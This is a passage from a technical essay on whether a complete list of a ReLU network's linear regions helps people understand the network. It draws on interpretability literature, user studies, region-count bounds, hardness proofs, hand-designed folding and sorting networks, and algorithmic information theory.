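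Lipton also describes a weaker standard, decomposability, which requires each part of a model to have an intuitive meaning. A test in a medical decision tree, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, can meet this standard, but an inequality on a weighted sum of 784 pixels does not. The credit network's inputs are easier to interpret than pixels, but its coefficients still have to be interpreted carefully. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune problems.

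Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that working through one calculation shows too little about the whole system. A program might have one simple path that leads straight to an error message, while the rest is impossible to follow. Even a person who could trace every path would have only a collection of individual cases, and would still need to know how the parts of the program work together.

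Creel therefore separates three kinds of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, in the form of high-level rules.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data.

A region-by-region description of a small network can reveal its algorithm, or at least a simple rule for its output. With a large network, the reader still has to find whatever high-level rule connects the rules for each region. Creel similarly argues that someone with a network's weights could trace how thousands of units respond to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each unit contributed.

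The list provides little structural transparency, because two networks with different numbers of layers can have exactly the same linear pieces. It provides even less run transparency, because the formulas describe exact arithmetic, while real computers round numbers and sometimes malfunction. Creel mentions cosmic rays that corrupt data in telescopes carried by balloons. The list also doesn't show where the data came from. If police arrest some groups more often for the same crimes, a program that predicts reoffending from arrest records will make biased predictions, but nobody could discover the reason from the program alone.

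### When researchers already know everything about a network

Researchers who have a network's weights already have a complete description of it. The 2015 article *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* discusses artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the behaviour of every unit and the full training history. It asks what it would mean to understand such a network, and whether people could understand it without measuring every detail.

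Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people who have all the facts about neural networks still do not grasp how they work. They think meaningful understanding requires a compact description, at least so far. For example, tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, which someone could list in full, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. No such short set of rules is known for Go. People have written many books of advice about the game, but any small set of rules leaves out much that would help a player do better.

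Lillicrap and Kording suspect that many trained networks are more like Go, because the world they learn about is full of details that follow from no general rule. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and a network that recognises everyday objects needs many such facts. At the time, researchers could not easily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions were unreadable.

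They therefore recommend studying how networks learn. The code that defines and trains a network can be less than 100 lines long, and people who understand it can change it and use it for new problems. This knowledge is useful, but an analyst who knew exactly how the bank trained its credit network would still not know why the network rejected a particular borrower.

Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility of a better description of trained networks, an "intermediate language" that would let people write a powerful network directly, without training it. Writing a network this way is a demanding test of understanding, but people can pass it in simple cases. Anyone who knows the |x − y| solution to XOR can write down the two-unit network. A list of regions for one of the trained XOR networks would be much less help.

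### Understanding without looking inside

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan challenges the assumption that people need to know how a model works at all, and distinguishes between understanding a model and using it to understand something else. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling used two types of coin on a board to study how neighbourhoods become segregated. Each coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. The board ends up segregated, even though no coin would move out of an evenly mixed area.

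People can learn from this model of segregation without knowing whether someone ran it on a checkerboard or a computer, or where any particular coin went. But they need evidence that real people move for reasons similar to those in the model. Without it, the model shows only how segregation could happen. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it does more than a model's complexity to prevent scientists from understanding the world through neural networks. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, notes that this view is common among other philosophers.

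If Sullivan is right, a region list is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding why people default on loans. The list might show that the network predicts more defaults among people who have recently moved house, but the bank would need evidence about borrowers to find out whether moving house has anything to do with default.

This does not show that the analyst understands the network. Sullivan agrees that anyone who asks how a simulation works needs to know the details of its algorithm. But the argument suggests that some details are unnecessary. In later work, Sullivan says that what matters is the high-level features a model relies on, not the inner details of how it works. A list of regions does not identify those features for the reader.

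### Experiments with people

Researchers can also test whether people can use an exact description. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, a 2020 survey study, measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and also asked how the formula would behave if one variable changed. There is no standard procedure for such tests, so the criteria for success differ between studies.

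In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared four ways of presenting a model: decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions involve weighted sums of several inputs. The 51 participants were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables, which they also found easiest to use. Larger models generally led to slower and less accurate answers.

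This partly favors region lists, since a list is a kind of table. But the conditions in a region list are weighted sums, like those in the oblique rules, and the list usually has far more rows than anything the participants saw.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of complexity give people the most trouble. They gave people sets of if-then rules about imaginary aliens' food and medicine. Participants had to predict an output, check a proposed output, or decide whether changing an input would change the result. Longer rule sets slowed people down, and rules that introduced new intermediate concepts slowed them down the most. Accuracy changed much less. People can apparently handle a somewhat longer description by taking more time, but this has limits when a list has thousands of rows.

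People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants used a linear model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see its coefficients.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large error about an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting it. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them. The coefficients were exact and numbered at most eight, so the problem did not come from an inaccurate or especially long explanation.

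Expertise does not guarantee understanding, even when people have all the facts. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people to judge whether sets of rules would keep a simulated robot safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen over time. Participants' average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

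Participants tended to assume the rules were valid, so they did better on valid rules than on faulty ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who already knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. This matters for region lists because people often want an exact description to check a system for faults. The rules in the experiment were unambiguous, but participants still had to work out what the rules implied in combination.

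These experiments all used descriptions much smaller than a complete region list, and the same difficulties would probably be worse with a large one.

### Chess trees that experts could not read

An early case from artificial intelligence shows the same problem in experts on the subject. In *Learning Efficient Classification Procedures and Their Application to Chess End Games* (1983), Ross Quinlan applied ID3, his program for learning decision trees from examples, to chess endgames in which one side has a king and rook and the other a king and knight. The program learned to tell whether the side with the knight would lose within a few moves.

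The resulting decision trees classified the positions correctly and were much faster than searching through possible moves, but chess experts could not make sense of them. Each question was about a feature that a player could check, so anyone could follow a path to the right answer. However, the order of the questions did not match any reasoning a player would recognise, and the experts could not turn the trees into advice about how to judge a position.

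Lipton's and Creel's distinctions help explain what went wrong. The trees were simulatable one position at a time, and their individual questions had clear meanings. But the experts lacked high-level rules that connected the questions.

Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett tried to solve this problem with a method called structured induction. In *Automatic Induction of Classification Rules for a Chess Endgame* (1982), they worked on a different ending, in which a king and pawn face a lone king. They first divided the ending into smaller problems that made sense to a chess player. The program then learned a small tree for each, instead of one large tree for the whole ending. The answers to the smaller problems became the questions in the tree above them.

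Shapiro later applied the method to a harder ending, with a king and rook against a king and a pawn one step from promotion. The questions in the top-level tree included whether White could safely capture the black rook and whether Black could delay the pawn's promotion. A reader could understand the tree at this level and consult the lower trees only to see how to answer one of its questions.

This seems to conflict with Lage and colleagues' finding that new intermediate concepts slowed participants down the most. The likely explanation is that those concepts were invented for the experiment, so people had to learn and remember them. Chess players already knew what it meant to delay a promotion, and a familiar name could stand for a whole group of conditions.

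Structured induction required a person to supply these concepts before the program started learning. That was possible in chess because players had developed a vocabulary for the game over centuries. A neural network trained on borrowers' records or images comes with no such vocabulary, and its useful intermediate concepts, if it has any, may not match the ones people already use.

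## How long is the list, and can it be written out?

A person can study a region list only if someone can write it out. The list's length depends mainly on the network's number of ReLU units, n, and number of inputs, d.

### The largest possible number of regions

A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns, and so at most 2ⁿ activation regions. That limit is about 4.2 million for 22 units and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100.

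A network with few inputs cannot reach the ceiling. Suppose it has two inputs and one hidden layer of three units. Each unit's boundary is a straight line, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, although there are eight patterns. In general, a network with one hidden layer has at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. For three lines in a plane this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the formula to a theorem that Zaslavsky published in 1975.

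Adding the boundaries one at a time shows where the formula comes from. Two crossing lines make four regions. A third line crosses each of them at most once, so they cut it into at most three segments. Each segment splits one region in two, so the third line adds at most three regions. With more inputs, each new boundary still adds one region for each piece the earlier boundaries cut it into.

If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum includes every C(n, i) and equals 2ⁿ. A single layer of 100 units that receives a 784-pixel image can therefore produce all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Gaines and Bi point out that every one-layer network has the maximum number of regions, apart from degenerate cases such as those with parallel boundaries.

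Extra layers raise the maximum number of regions because the boundary of a later unit can bend. Gaines and Bi draw a two-input example in which three first-layer units make seven regions. The boundary of one second-layer unit then forms a closed loop through six of them, which brings the total to 13, whereas four straight lines could make at most 11.

The effect of many layers is easiest to see in a network with one input. The first layer can produce a function that zigzags between 0 and 1. Each slope of the zigzag covers the second layer's full range of inputs, so the second layer repeats its own zigzag on every slope. Serra and colleagues proved that if every layer of such a network has at least three units, the maximum number of regions is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1), where nᵢ is the number of units in layer i and L is the number of layers. With four units per layer, the maximum is 5 regions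 for one layer, 25 for two and 125 for three.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, had already used zigzags to build networks with several inputs. They divided the units in each layer among the inputs, so that each input had its own zigzag, and the numbers of regions multiplied. For L layers of w units each, with w at least as large as d, some choice of weights gives at least

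⌊w/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) × [C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, d)]

regions, where ⌊w/d⌋ is w/d rounded down. The number of layers is in the exponent, so the bound grows exponentially with depth whenever w is at least twice d. With 10 inputs and five layers of 20 units, it is about 6.8 × 10¹⁷, and every further layer of 20 units multiplies it by 1,024.

### How much space the list takes

A smaller network, with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and one output, has 1,201 parameters: 1,000 weights and 100 biases in the hidden layer, and 100 weights and one bias in the output layer. At four bytes each, they fit in less than 5 kilobytes.

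This network has up to 1.94 × 10¹³ regions by the one-layer formula. Each region's affine map has ten coefficients and a constant, so the maps alone would contain up to about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ numbers. They would take up about 850 terabytes, nearly 180 billion times as much space as the network.

Each row also needs the inequalities that define its region. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights, regions have on average no more than 2d faces, however many units and layers the network has. In this example the average is just under 20 faces, and each face adds 11 numbers to the row. The full list would occupy about 18 petabytes. Reading it at one row per second would take about 615,000 years, so even if a short rule described all the rows, nobody could find it by reading them.

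The list could be stored in less space. All the inequalities in a one-layer network come from the same 100 boundaries, so each row could give its activation pattern in 100 bits and refer to a shared table of boundaries. The affine maps would still need 850 terabytes. Instead of storing the maps, a computer could work out each one from its pattern when needed, but it would need the network's weights. The list would then be only an index of the patterns that occur.

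### Typical networks have fewer regions

Montúfar and colleagues chose the weights of their deep networks to produce as many regions as possible, but ordinary training does not optimize for the number of regions. In two papers published in 2019, Hanin and Rolnick studied how many regions a network has on average when its weights are random. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) reports their finding that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units.

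For a network with d inputs and at least d units, Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* gives an upper bound on the average number of activation regions per unit of volume:

(Tn)^d / d!

Here d! is d × (d − 1) × … × 1, and T is a constant that depends on the distribution of the weights and biases. The exponent depends on the number of inputs but not the number of layers. For 100 units and 10 inputs, setting T to 1 gives about 2.8 × 10¹³ regions. This is close to the maximum for a single layer and far below the 6.8 × 10¹⁷ that a specially designed deep network can reach.

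Exact counts in small trained networks are consistent with this. Gaines and Bi trained networks with five inputs to separate three clusters of points and listed every region. The table compares their average counts with the results of the two formulas above.

| Hidden layers of 16 units | Regions in trained networks | Maximum for the same units in one layer | Regions that some network of this shape has, at least |
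|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 243,000 | 1.67 million |
| 3 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 407 million |
| 4 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 98.8 billion |

The trained networks had about as many regions as they would have had with all their units in one layer. The four-layer networks had roughly 20,000 times fewer regions than a network of the same shape can have.

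However, a short list is not necessarily a good sign. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on randomly labelled points and counted the regions within a bounded area. Adding points made the task harder but could sharply reduce the number of regions in the trained network. In the hardest cases, the networks with few regions often failed to separate the classes at all.

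Hanin and Rolnick's bound also does little to limit the length of the list for images, because its exponent is the number of inputs. In Gaines and Bi's largest networks, going from four inputs to five raised the average count from 624,000 to 5.03 million, and the images of handwritten digits have 784 inputs. If the number of units, n, is smaller than the number of inputs, the bound is 2ⁿ. With 784 inputs and 1,000 units, the formula gives about 10⁴²¹ even when T is 1, which is more than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) patterns that are possible.

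Convolutional layers apply the same weights at many positions in an image, which lowers the maximum number of regions. But *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a single convolutional layer with random weights reaches this lower maximum on average.

### How far exact enumeration has got

Serra and colleagues published what they describe as the first exact counts of regions for trained networks. Their networks recognised handwritten digits and had 22 hidden units in two layers. They gave each unit a variable that could be 0 or 1, then used an optimisation program to find every combination of these values that an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 could produce.

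The running time depended heavily on how they divided the units between the layers. Their upper bound is only 23 regions with one unit in the first layer and 21 in the second, but more than four million with 19 and three. On a machine with 40 processors, the median running time for the second arrangement was about 450,000 times as long as for the first.

Newer algorithms can handle more units if there are few inputs. Gaines and Bi listed every region of networks with 64 units and five inputs, each of which had about five million regions. These networks are among the largest for which researchers have reported a complete list. Gaines and Bi's search solves one linear program per unit for every region it finds, which comes to more than 300 million for a network of this size. The largest searches took up to 12 hours on 32 processors.

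Gaines and Bi could not list every region of a network that predicted Californian house prices from eight features. The network was tiny by current standards, with one hidden layer of 128 units and 1,281 parameters, but by the one-layer formula it has about 1.53 trillion regions. They stopped the search after 8 million, or about one in 190,000. At five million regions every 12 hours, the full search would take about 400 years.

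For their two image networks, they treated the outputs of an earlier layer as the inputs and studied only the layers after it, rather than trying to list regions of pixels. For handwritten digits this left five inputs and three layers of eight units, and they completed the list. For colour photographs it left ten inputs and two layers of 64 units, and they again stopped at 8 million regions. Even the completed list describes only how the last layers respond to features computed by the first layer, not which images produce those features.

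Another compromise is to restrict the list to part of the input space. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists every region inside a bounded area, defined for example by a minimum and maximum for each input. This is sensible when the limits are narrow, but a box that contains every possible 784-pixel image still has 784 dimensions.

### Why there is no quick way to count

Faster computers and better algorithms will extend these limits somewhat, but there is reason to think that no algorithm can remove them. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region they examined. #P is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many solutions a logic puzzle has. An algorithm counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast algorithm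 for any #P-hard problem would provide fast algorithms for every problem in #P, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

This does not contradict the one-layer formula, which gives the count immediately but is exact only when the boundaries do not line up in special ways, as when many of them meet at one point. The proof relies on networks whose boundaries all pass through the origin. For almost all other one-layer networks, counting the regions is easy and only writing them out is impractical.

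Deeper networks are harder to analyze. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one linear piece, so a fast method for deciding this would also give fast methods for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as deciding whether a logic puzzle has a solution.

To prove this, Stargalla and colleagues turn a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose the puzzle has two statements, the first must be false, and at least one must be true. If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, the four possible answers are the corners of a square. The network has a unit for each condition, which outputs 0 at corners where the condition holds and 1 where it fails. Other units compute a function that is 0 at the corners and negative everywhere else. The final unit takes this function, adds a small positive constant, subtracts the outputs of the condition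 units and applies the ReLU.

The output is a small bump around (0, 1), the only solution, and 0 everywhere else. If the puzzle had no solution, the output would be 0 everywhere and the network would have a single linear piece. A fast method for checking whether such networks have more than one piece would therefore also be a fast method for checking whether such puzzles have solutions. A puzzle with 100 statements has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, and there may be a bump at only one of them.

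This result applies to linear pieces, not activation regions. The same question is trivial for activation regions, because one first-layer unit with a nonzero weight is enough to create two of them.

Estimating the number of linear pieces is also hard. For networks with three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues modified the construction so that each solution to the puzzle adds exactly 2^d pieces. A puzzle without solutions then gives one piece, and any other puzzle gives at least 2^d + 1. Even an estimate that was wrong by a factor of nearly 2^d would be enough to tell whether the puzzle had a solution, so computing such an estimate is NP-hard. They proved a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers, and the question is open for one.

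All these proofs concern the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that counting regions may be faster in trained networks, since there is evidence that trained networks have fewer. They also warn that the regions can still be hard to count when a network has relatively few.

Time is a bigger problem than memory. A computer can count activation regions by testing all 2ⁿ patterns in turn and storing only a running total. This would take exponentially long, and it would give the number of regions without listing them.

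### Listing only the regions that contain data

Defenders of region lists can reply that almost all of these regions are irrelevant. Most combinations of 784 pixels look like static, and nobody will ever show them to the network. If only regions that contain real data matter, the list needs at most one row per data point.

Listing only the regions that the data reach saves a great deal of space. The Californian housing data contain 20,640 records, which can fall in at most 20,640 of the network's 1.53 trillion regions. The affine maps for those regions would take up less than a megabyte, although this is still up to 145 times as many numbers as the network contains. A partial list can also be useful for prediction. Joyce and Verschelde propose storing a region's affine map so that the computer can make faster predictions for later inputs in that region.

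The rows for visited regions tend to be longer than average, because these regions tend to have more faces and each face adds an inequality to the row. Gaines and Bi located 10,000 training points in each of their networks for houses, digits and photographs, and the regions that contained those points tended to have more than 2d faces.

Evidence is mixed on whether data points lie well inside their regions. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 4s and worked out which units might switch within a small distance of each image. If C units might switch, the surrounding area contains parts of at most 2^C regions. During training, the boundaries tended to move away from the training images, which supports the idea that a few regions are enough. But by the same measure, the areas around training images tended to contain more regions than the areas around arbitrary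 points.

A partial list is also much less useful if new inputs often fall outside it. This would rarely happen with the unconstrained network for boots and bags, whose 8,000 training images shared only 78 regions. It would probably happen often with the credit-scoring network, because its roughly 7,900 training records were spread over 7,423 regions, so more than 6,900 borrowers must each have been the only one in their region.

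The Good–Turing estimate takes the share of observations that are the only one of their kind as the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. By this estimate, nearly nine out of ten new borrowers would land in a region that was not on the list. The bank could use the network to add the missing row each time, as OpenBox does, but then the list could not replace the network. Nobody could use the list to check a claim about all possible borrowers, either.

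The missing regions may also be the important ones. Wei and colleagues warn that sampling can systematically miss small regions near the boundary between two classes, where a slight change to the input changes the answer. A list based only on real images may omit the region containing the altered 9 that a digit network classified as a 5. For the networks that Stargalla and colleagues built from logic puzzles, a list based only on sampled data points would show an output of 0 in every region unless one of those points lay close to a solution.

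## What structure does the list fail to show?

The length of a region list is a practical obstacle, but even someone who could read all of it might not understand the network. One way to find out what the list leaves out is to study networks that people already understand because they chose every weight. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, builds several such networks by first writing an algorithm and then working out weights that implement it.

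### A square from three folds

One of these networks approximates x² for inputs between 0 and 1, using straight segments in place of the curve. It relies on the identity

x² = (1 − x)² + 2x − 1.

A network that can square numbers up to 1/2 can also square numbers up to 1. When x is greater than 1/2, it squares 1 − x, which is less than 1/2, and then adds 2x − 1. Huybrechs calls replacing x with 1 − x a fold, because it resembles folding a strip of paper in the middle so that the right half lies on the left. The same method reduces numbers up to 1/2 to numbers up to 1/4, and so on. In general, a fold at a point p replaces any x above p with 2p − x and adds 4px − 4p² after squaring.

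After three folds, at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, every input has moved to between 0 and 1/8. The network then divides the folded number by 8, which gives the exact square at both ends of this interval, and makes the additions in reverse order.

Suppose x is 0.8. The first fold turns it into 0.2. The second leaves it unchanged, because 0.2 is below 1/4, and the third turns it into 0.05. Dividing by 8 gives 0.00625. Undoing the third fold adds 0.0375, undoing the second adds nothing, and undoing the first adds 0.6. The output is 0.64375, and the correct square is 0.64.

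The network has eight linear pieces:

| Inputs | Output | Folds that move the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/8 | x/8 | none |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 3x/8 − 2/64 | third |
| 1/4 to 3/8 | 5x/8 − 6/64 | second and third |
| 3/8 to 1/2 | 7x/8 − 12/64 | second |
| 1/2 to 5/8 | 9x/8 − 20/64 | first and second |
| 5/8 to 3/4 | 11x/8 − 30/64 | all three |
| 3/4 to 7/8 | 13x/8 − 42/64 | first and third |
| 7/8 to 1 | 15x/8 − 56/64 | first |

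The input 0.8 falls in the seventh row, which also gives 0.64375. The first two columns are the list of pieces, and the third column comes from knowing the algorithm.

A reader could notice that the coefficient of x rises by 2/8 from each row to the next, and someone who plotted the segments might recognise x². But the formulas contain no sign of folding. A network that does no folding, with a single hidden layer of eight units, can produce exactly the same eight pieces. One unit receives x and supplies the first slope of 1/8. The others receive x − 1/8, x − 2/8 and so on up to x − 7/8, and each adds 1/4 to the slope when it switches on.

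Each extra fold doubles the number of pieces and cuts the largest error to a quarter. With 20 folds, the default in Huybrechs's code, there are 1,048,576 pieces, and a network with one hidden layer would need about as many units. Huybrechs points out that a single if-statement, applied again at every fold, produces all the pieces. It checks whether the number is above the fold point and, if so, adds the correction. Someone who knows this rule can go from 3 folds to 20 by changing one number.

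### Sorting sixteen numbers

Huybrechs's sorting network sorts several numbers into ascending order. Its basic part compares two numbers, x and y, and puts the smaller one first. ReLU units can do this exactly, because the smaller number is y − max(0, y − x) and the larger is y + max(0, x − y). Two more units pass y along unchanged, so each comparison uses four units.

The network follows a method called bitonic sort, which compares the same positions in the same order whatever the numbers are. Sorting four numbers takes three rounds of two comparisons. Suppose the inputs are 7, 2, 9 and 4. The first round puts the first pair in ascending order and the second pair in descending order, which gives 2, 7, 9, 4. The second round compares the first position with the third and the second with the fourth, which gives 2, 4, 9, 7. The last round compares neighbours and gives 2, 4, 7, 9.

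A network that sorts N different numbers must rearrange them differently for each possible input order. Each rearrangement is a separate affine map, so the network has N! linear pieces. Four numbers give 24 pieces and sixteen give about 2.1 × 10¹³, but the network for sixteen numbers has only about 1,400 nonzero weights. Its list of activation regions would be even longer, because some of its units also switch when a number changes sign.

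Each row is easy to read. Its inequalities put the inputs in some order, and its output is the inputs in that order. After a few rows, most readers would guess that the network sorts. To confirm the guess from the list alone, they would have to check every row, which would take about 660,000 years at one row per second.

Someone who knows how the network works can instead rely on a proof that covers every order of the inputs at once. The proof is fairly intricate, according to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Huybrechs quotes as calling the method "not at all obvious".

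A network can be understandable even when it is very large and the list of its linear pieces is far larger. Huybrechs's largest network sorts 16,384 numbers. It has 107 layers and 112 billion parameters, and the number of its linear pieces has nearly 62,000 digits. Huybrechs still describes the sorting network as one "which we can completely understand". This is reasonable because about 20 lines of code specify the whole algorithm and every comparison works the same way.

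Only 15.4 million of the example's 112 billion parameters are nonzero, and Huybrechs acknowledges that such sparse networks are special cases that give little insight into dense ones. These networks were also designed by a person, and a trained network of the same size may not follow any algorithm a person could state.

### What disappears when the layers are multiplied out

Each row of the list has a single matrix, made by multiplying the layers' matrices together. A reader can't tell from this matrix which ones were multiplied, just as the number 12 could come from 3 times 4 or 2 times 6. Schlüter and colleagues note that they can no longer trace the history of operations once they have put affine maps into this standard form.

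The list omits the network's intermediate results as well as its steps. The four-number network computes the smaller number in each pair in the first round, and both later rounds use those results, but each of the 24 rows in the list uses only the raw inputs. Similarly, the folding network treats 0.2 and 0.8 alike after the first fold, but the list puts them in different rows with different formulas.

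Intermediate results are often the variables that people find meaningful. For example, "the smaller of the first two numbers" is easy to grasp and would help a reader follow the rest of the calculation. Losing these results matters more for images. Even if a hidden unit responded to something a person could name, such as a vertical stroke, the rows would show only weighted sums of pixels.

Symmetry is also hard to see in the list. A sorted output does not depend on the order of the inputs, so swapping two inputs turns one row into another. All 24 rows are the same row with the labels changed, but a reader can discover this only by comparing rows.

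The list scatters the work of a single part across many rows. If someone deletes the last comparison between the first and second positions in the four-number network, the network fails whenever the smallest input is in the third or fourth place. Given 7, 4, 9 and 2, for instance, it outputs 4, 2, 7, 9. Removing this one comparison out of six makes 12 of the 24 rows wrong. An engineer would see the single gap in the diagram, but someone with only the list would have to work out what a dozen faulty formulas had in common.

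### Working back from the boundaries

Some of the lost structure can be recovered from the boundaries between regions. Rolnick and Kording prove in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that, for almost all weights, the boundary of a later unit bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. So if two boundaries cross and one bends, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. If the units are in neighbouring layers, the bend also reveals the weight that connects them.

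If the boundaries of every pair of connected units cross, and neighbouring regions always have different formulas, one can work out the number of layers and all the hidden-layer weights from the boundaries, up to reordering and rescaling. In experiments, Rolnick and Kording recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

The method cannot help with the folding network because that network has only one input, so the boundaries between its regions are single points, which cannot bend. Where the method does work, it produces the network's weights, which whoever compiled the list already had.

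### The same information in a longer form

The list and the weights contain almost the same information, in a sense that algorithmic information theory makes precise. The theory measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. This length is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a one-line loop can print. The digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a fixed program can translate one language into the other.

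Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, restate a basic property of this measure:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

Here f is any computable procedure and c is a constant. Let x be a network's weights, stored to a finite number of digits, and let f be the procedure that finds every region and prints its row. Then f(x) is the region list. The procedure is the same for every network, so its length is constant. The list's complexity is therefore at most the complexity of the weights plus a constant.

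The previous section described a network with 1,201 parameters whose full list would fill about 18 petabytes, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ bits. The weights take up fewer than 39,000 bits. Even if the program that generates the list from the weights were a million bits long, the list would contain only about a million bits of information, and the rest would be redundant. In this sense, the list adds nothing to the weights. It can even contain less information than they do, because different weights can produce the same linear pieces.

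A region list implies the structure it fails to show, but what a person can learn from the list depends on how much computing power they have. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. With unlimited computing power, someone could predict the grid by applying the rules repeatedly. Anyone else would do better to learn about the shapes that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, even though these shapes aren't part of the rules. For them, the shapes are a more useful description than the rules or a complete record of the grid. Similarly, the most useful description of a network may be something other than its weights or its region list.

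Finzi and colleagues therefore define epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract. They prove that structure can be almost completely hidden from such an observer. Their example is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast algorithm can tell from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity, but the observer finds almost no structure in it.

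ReLU networks, like those Stargalla and colleagues built from logic puzzles, can carry out logical operations on zeros and ones. Someone could therefore build a network whose list looks patternless under any practical analysis, even though a short program explains all of it. This isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such networks, but it shows that someone with the complete list may still be unable to find the rule.

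### Why no general method finds the shortest description

No program can take an arbitrary list and return its shortest description. The reason is related to a paradox that Bédard (2025) explains in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. The phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" has 19 syllables, so it does describe that number.

Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. A short program could then use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of more than a million bits. But that short program would itself be a description of the string, and far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So no program can calculate the complexity of every string.

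Trying more programs and keeping the shortest one that prints the list gets closer to the answer. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that this is extremely slow, and that there is generally no way to tell whether the current best answer is a good one. Ordinary compression software gives a rough upper limit on complexity, but it looks for particular kinds of pattern, such as repeated strings. It would probably miss the rule behind a million rows of the folding list, because the rows all contain different numbers.

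These results rule out a method that works for every list, but people can still find short descriptions of some lists, for example by recognising x² in the eight rows above.

### What merging can recover

A more modest approach is to store identical parts only once, as Schlüter and colleagues do when they merge duplicate branches of their decision trees. In the seven-region network from the first section, merging can let the four rows with the output −y share one endpoint.

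Merging combines only exact duplicates, however, so each different formula still needs its own endpoint. The folding network has eight different formulas, so its tree needs at least eight endpoints. The tree for sorting four numbers needs at least 24, and the tree for sorting sixteen needs at least 2.1 × 10¹³. Both networks repeat a procedure, but it produces a different result each time.

The list also fails to show the repetition in periodic functions. Huybrechs describes a network that approximates the cosine function over a limited range. Adding ten folding layers at the front extends the range 1,024-fold, and the network reuses the same calculation throughout. The segments in the list repeat the same wave. But each repeat of a sloping segment is at a different position on the x-axis and so has a different constant in its formula, which means merging does not combine the repeats.

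Trained networks offer even fewer duplicates. Schlüter and colleagues observe that the conditions in their trees depend on continuous quantities, so two conditions have practically no chance of coinciding. They can reduce a tree until any further merging or deletion would change the function, but a different tree for the same network might still be smaller. For simpler kinds of decision diagram, asking the questions in one fixed order guarantees a unique smallest form. Schlüter and colleagues rejected a fixed order for neural networks because it would typically make the size of the trees doubly exponential in the number of units, meaning the exponent itself would grow exponentially.

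They also describe an operation that suggests a better way to preserve structure. A computer can turn each layer into a small tree and then combine the trees by substituting the formulas of one into the questions of the next. In the folding network, each fold is a tree with two branches, and combining three of them produces a tree with eight. If the computer stopped before combining them, the repetition would be easy to see, but the result would be a series of steps instead of a list of input regions, and it would look much like the original network.

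### Does every network have a short rule?

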